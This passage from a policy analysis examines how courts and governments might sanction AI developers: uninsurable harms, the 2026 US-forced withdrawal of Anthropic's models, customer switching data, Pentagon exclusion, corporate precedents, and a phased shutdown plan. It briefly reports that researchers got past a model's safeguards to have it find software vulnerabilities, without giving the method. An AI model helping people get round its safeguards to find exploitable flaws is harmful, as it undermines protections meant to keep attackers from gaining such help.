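Some disasters would cost more than any insurer or industry pool could pay. Trout and colleagues treat losses above $50 billion as almost uninsurable in ordinary private markets, so even the running example is too large. They put the direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion. All US property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion available to absorb unexpected losses. A government could borrow more than that, but victims would then help pay for their own compensation through taxes, and there would be nobody to compensate after human extinction.

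Other harms are uninsurable because no court would hold a developer responsible for them. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model, which helps rivals catch up and pushes another developer to release a dangerous model too soon. The first company would owe nothing to the people harmed by the dangerous model, even though it contributed to the harm. Election disinformation can do serious damage without giving any one person a claim for a measurable loss. Schwarcz and Wolff add mass job losses, since a worker replaced by AI usually has no right to damages from the company that built it.

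## Whether a company that many depend on can be restricted or closed

Money cannot make up for the worst disasters, so a court that expects one has a strong reason to stop the developer before it happens. But hospitals, government offices and other companies' software rely on the leading models, and switching those models off harms people who did nothing wrong.

If 300 million people use a model and each would lose $2 worth of time a week without it, a four-week shutdown would cost them $2.4 billion. A fine of the same size would fall on the company's owners instead. The shutdown is worth its cost to users only if it prevents harm that a fine or a narrower order would not. A shutdown is harder to justify when a company has more users, so a careless company can protect itself from severe sanctions by growing.

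### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US government forced both off the market. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older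 models stayed available.

The government cited national security, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including competitors', could identify the same ones. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had already tried to persuade Anthropic to delay the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

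No court or agency had found that Anthropic broke the law, so the withdrawal was not a penalty for proven misconduct. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" only if the company disobeyed.

The legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government plausibly had the authority. But export-control experts told the Miami Herald that the export rules do not cover remote use, which is how people normally use AI models. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the agency responsible for export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

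On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, so users were still partly affected after the controls ended. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

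If the danger was real, the government was right not to wait for a trial. But Anthropic fixed the problem in less than three weeks, and the government's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. A deadline to install a better filter might have achieved much the same result without cutting off anyone's access.

### How customers switched and what it cost

The withdrawal hurt some of the people the government wanted to protect. About 100 security experts signed an open letter arguing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders," as Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. Their argument is plausible, but there is no public estimate of how many attacks succeeded as a result.

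The effect on Anthropic's business is easier to measure. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, used its data to count the US businesses that pay for Anthropic's products. Hammond (2026) reported Anthropic's revenue in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

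| Measure | Before | Around the withdrawal | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic | 19.1% (2–8 June) | 20.7% (9–15 June), then 17.6% (23–29 June) | No figure |
| Share of US businesses paying Anthropic | 41.0% (May) | 42.4% (June) | 43.5% (July) |
| Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate | $47 billion (May) | Growth slowed (June) | $65 billion (July) |

GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained the most on OpenRouter, where its share rose from zero to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. However, Z.ai released a strong new model on 16 June, which would probably have won customers anyway. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the second and fourth weeks of June and was still higher than before Fable 5 came out. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most, so other customers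 probably moved even less.

Anthropic has not published what 18 days without Fable 5 cost it, but a rough estimate is $255 million. Anthropic's revenue in May was about $129 million a day, and Fable 5 later accounted for about 11% of spending on Anthropic's models among the companies Ramp tracks. The estimate assumes that Fable 5 would have brought in the same share of revenue in June. The real loss was probably smaller, because many customers used Anthropic's older models instead. The estimate is about 250 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53, even though Anthropic had not broken any rule.

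### Exclusion from government business

A government can also stop buying from a developer without affecting the public. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions, and in early March 2026 it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The dispute was over contract terms, and the Pentagon did not accuse Anthropic of harming anyone.

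The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

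Anthropic's other customers could ignore its dispute with the government, and the company gained more of them. The share of US businesses paying for its products rose by more than six percentage points in March and overtook OpenAI's in April, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). The government decided to stop using Claude, but President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to do so, which suggests that even a determined customer cannot replace a model immediately.

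Exclusion is easy to abuse because officials can use it against a supplier that disagrees with them. Transformer argued that this feud made it hard to tell whether the June withdrawal was about safety. The government's procedure for contractors that break the law is fairer because it gives them notice and a chance to respond. In 2012, the government suspended BP from new federal contracts over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but left existing contracts in place, so BP kept supplying fuel to the military. The suspension ended in 2014 after BP agreed to safety and ethics reforms and outside audits. A similar suspension would suit an AI developer that had concealed accidents from the agencies using its models.

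### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual example of a sanction that went too far. When regulators began to investigate the energy company Enron, whose accounts Andersen had audited, Andersen staff destroyed documents about it. The Justice Department indicted the whole firm in March 2002. Clients left before the trial began, a jury convicted Andersen in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had never done any work for Enron.

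In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. The ruling came too late to save the firm. The fine had been only $500,000. Nearly all of the harm came from losing clients who no longer trusted its audits and from a rule that barred convicted firms from auditing public companies.

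Andersen's clients coped reasonably well because they could hire one of four other large firms, though they had less choice afterward. Its employees suffered more. The case also appears to be unusual. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Andersen's business depended on trust, which Enron's collapse had already damaged. An AI developer would be more likely to survive a conviction, because it sells a working product and does not need a license that the conviction would cancel.

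Prosecutors treated the bank HSBC much more gently. In 2012 it admitted that poor controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million and that it had violated US sanctions. It paid $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after five years if the bank kept its promises. In 2016, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank. British officials had warned that a prosecution could cause a financial crisis.

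The US agreement to defer prosecution spared HSBC's customers, but it did not quickly fix the bank's controls against money laundering. In 2021 a British regulator fined HSBC £64 million for weak controls between 2010 and 2018, which included all five years of the agreement. The prosecutors' main threat was to revive the charges, but HSBC had reason to doubt they would, because they had already been unwilling to risk a trial.

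The case of the French bank BNP Paribas shows that prosecutors had another option. In 2014 the bank pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions and paid almost $9 billion. New York's banking regulator also barred the units responsible from handling certain dollar payments for a year. The ban began six months later, which gave customers time to make other arrangements. BNP Paribas stayed in business, and its customers kept their accounts. A court could likewise convict or fine an AI developer and restrict only the part of the company that caused the harm.

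### Whether a leading developer is too important to fail

A company is too important to fail if its collapse would hurt so many others that the government would have to rescue it. Expecting a rescue makes a company less careful. If its owners have $100 billion at stake and believe there is a 40% chance that the government would save their investment, they will act as if they had only $60 billion to lose.

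Trout argues that this problem arises in AI if an accident is bad enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the industry too critical to lose. Trout thinks the warnings of catastrophe satisfy the first condition and that the second becomes more likely over time. The government could rescue the company with cheap loans, generous contracts or free emergency services. But a disaster might instead provoke a regulatory crackdown, and a company that expects one has more reason to be careful. Trout also found little sign that taxpayers subsidized the companies behind the Deepwater Horizon spill.

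OpenAI's financial ties to other companies are a stronger reason to rescue it than people's use of its chatbot. Some of its computing suppliers have borrowed to build data centers for it, so if it failed, the losses could spread to chipmakers, construction companies and lenders. In 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG mainly because of what AIG owed to other financial companies.

The Trump administration has said it would not bail out a developer. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief raised the possibility of government support for its borrowing, the White House adviser David Sacks said the country had at least five leading developers and that others would replace one that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. Such statements are easy to make before a crisis, but Sacks's argument depends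 on whether customers can switch to another developer, which can be checked.

Many businesses already have an alternative if one AI developer is restricted or closed. Of those that use OpenAI or Anthropic, 52% use both, according to Ramp. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies and found that 81% were testing or using models from at least three families. They also concluded that switching models was becoming harder. Their employer, the venture capital firm a16z, has invested in OpenAI and benefits if OpenAI's customers stay, but the conclusion makes sense because a company that has built agents into its payroll or medical records has to test a new model on every task before relying on it.

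These figures probably overstate how easily everyone could move at once. A customer that pays for two products may not be able to do all its work with only one of them. The other developers would also need enough computing power for millions of new users, and advanced chips are scarce. The June withdrawal did not test a move on that scale, because Anthropic's older models kept running. Customers also cannot switch if the government restricts several developers together. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval, as Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

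On this evidence, no single developer is too important to fail if its customers have several months to leave. That would not hold for an overnight closure of ChatGPT, but even then the government could keep the service running without protecting its owners. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, public money kept its factories open while its shareholders lost almost everything. If investors in AI companies expected the same treatment, a rescue would give them no reason to be careless.

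### Restrictions that leave the service running

The simplest way to protect users is to restrict new models and leave existing ones alone. If a court had stopped the kind of internal test that led to the July intrusion, ChatGPT's users would have noticed nothing at first. After a year or so, their product might have been worse than Claude, and they could have switched. This restriction would not be enough if the released models had the same dangerous flaw as the new ones.

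A cap on growth, like the one the Federal Reserve imposed on Wells Fargo, also spares existing customers. But it would cost an AI developer far more than it cost the bank. Anthropic's revenue grew almost sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, so a cap at its January level would have held it to about $9 billion a year instead of $65 billion. New customers would also have had to go elsewhere. A cap on the computing power a company may use to train new models would put pressure on its leaders without turning customers away, and inspectors could check compliance against data center records.

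A more drastic option is to transfer the service to another operator. When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over and often sells it within days. In May 2023 it sold First Republic Bank to JPMorgan Chase early one morning, and the branches opened as usual that day. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale is likewise meant to keep its chatbots running under a new owner, although no safety regulator chose the buyer.

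Some AI models would be technically easier to transfer because other companies already offer them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. Any of them could probably keep an existing model running for a while. Finding a suitable permanent owner would be harder. Few companies have enough computing power, and most of those that do are major AI companies, so selling to one of them would reduce competition, just as the First Republic sale made the largest US bank larger. The new owner would also need staff who understood the model's safeguards. No US agency has powers over AI developers like those the FDIC has over banks, so a court would have to appoint someone to run the transfer.

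### What banks' wind-down plans require

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to plan for their own failure. Each bank has to explain how it could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue and identify the services that other companies could not do without. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans. If a bank does not fix an inadequate plan, the agencies can make it hold more capital or limit its growth, and eventually make it sell parts of its business.

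Regulators have used these powers. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. Wells Fargo's revised plan also failed, and in December they barred the bank from setting up foreign banking units or buying nonbank companies until it submitted a better plan.

A plan for a bank's failure may still go unused when the bank fails. Swiss regulators had one ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but they feared that using it would spread the crisis, so they arranged for UBS, a rival, to buy the bank. AI developers are easier to close than banks in one respect, because their users don't stand to lose their savings and so have less reason to panic.

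### A plan for a developer with 500 million users

Suppose a developer with 500 million users has repeatedly disobeyed milder orders, and a court decides to close it. Its competitors need a month to prepare, and can then take 100 million new users a month. An orderly shutdown would therefore take six months. The plan could work like this:

1. On the first day, the company stops training new models and running dangerous tests. Outside engineers take control of its unreleased models.
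2. In the first week, it stops accepting new customers. It also stops changing its released models, so that other companies' software keeps working.
3. During the first month, hospitals, emergency services and other public bodies choose a replacement and start testing it. They can stay until the end, because they need the most time.
4. At the end of each of the next five months, another 100 million users leave. They get 30 days' notice and a copy of their conversations that they can take to a competitor.
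5. After six months, the public service closes. If some hospitals still cannot move, a cloud company runs one model for them for a limited time.
6. A custodian keeps sealed copies of the models as evidence until all lawsuits end, and then deletes them.

If the service costs $2 billion a month to run for everyone, and that cost falls in proportion to the number of users, closing it over six months would cost about $8 billion. Subscriptions would cover part of this, but many subscribers would leave early. The company would therefore need to set money aside in advance, where its lenders could not claim it, and promise bonuses to engineers who stay until the end.

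The greatest risk is that users ignore the schedule. If 300 million of them tried to switch to competitors in the first week, the competitors' services could slow down or fail for everyone, including the hospitals. Competitors could respond by giving public bodies priority and making other new users wait.

The developer would write the first draft of the plan for its own closure, and would have an interest in making closure look impossible. A regulator could test the plan by having a few hospitals use a competitor's model for one day each year. The results would show which customers could not switch, and would make a threat to close the company more believable.

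Nothing OpenAI did in July would justify closing it, but a closure plan would also help with milder sanctions. If the plan showed which customers depended on which models, a judge could restrict one model without accidentally cutting off a hospital. No US law appears to require an AI developer to prepare such a plan, though California could ask for one in a settlement with OpenAI.
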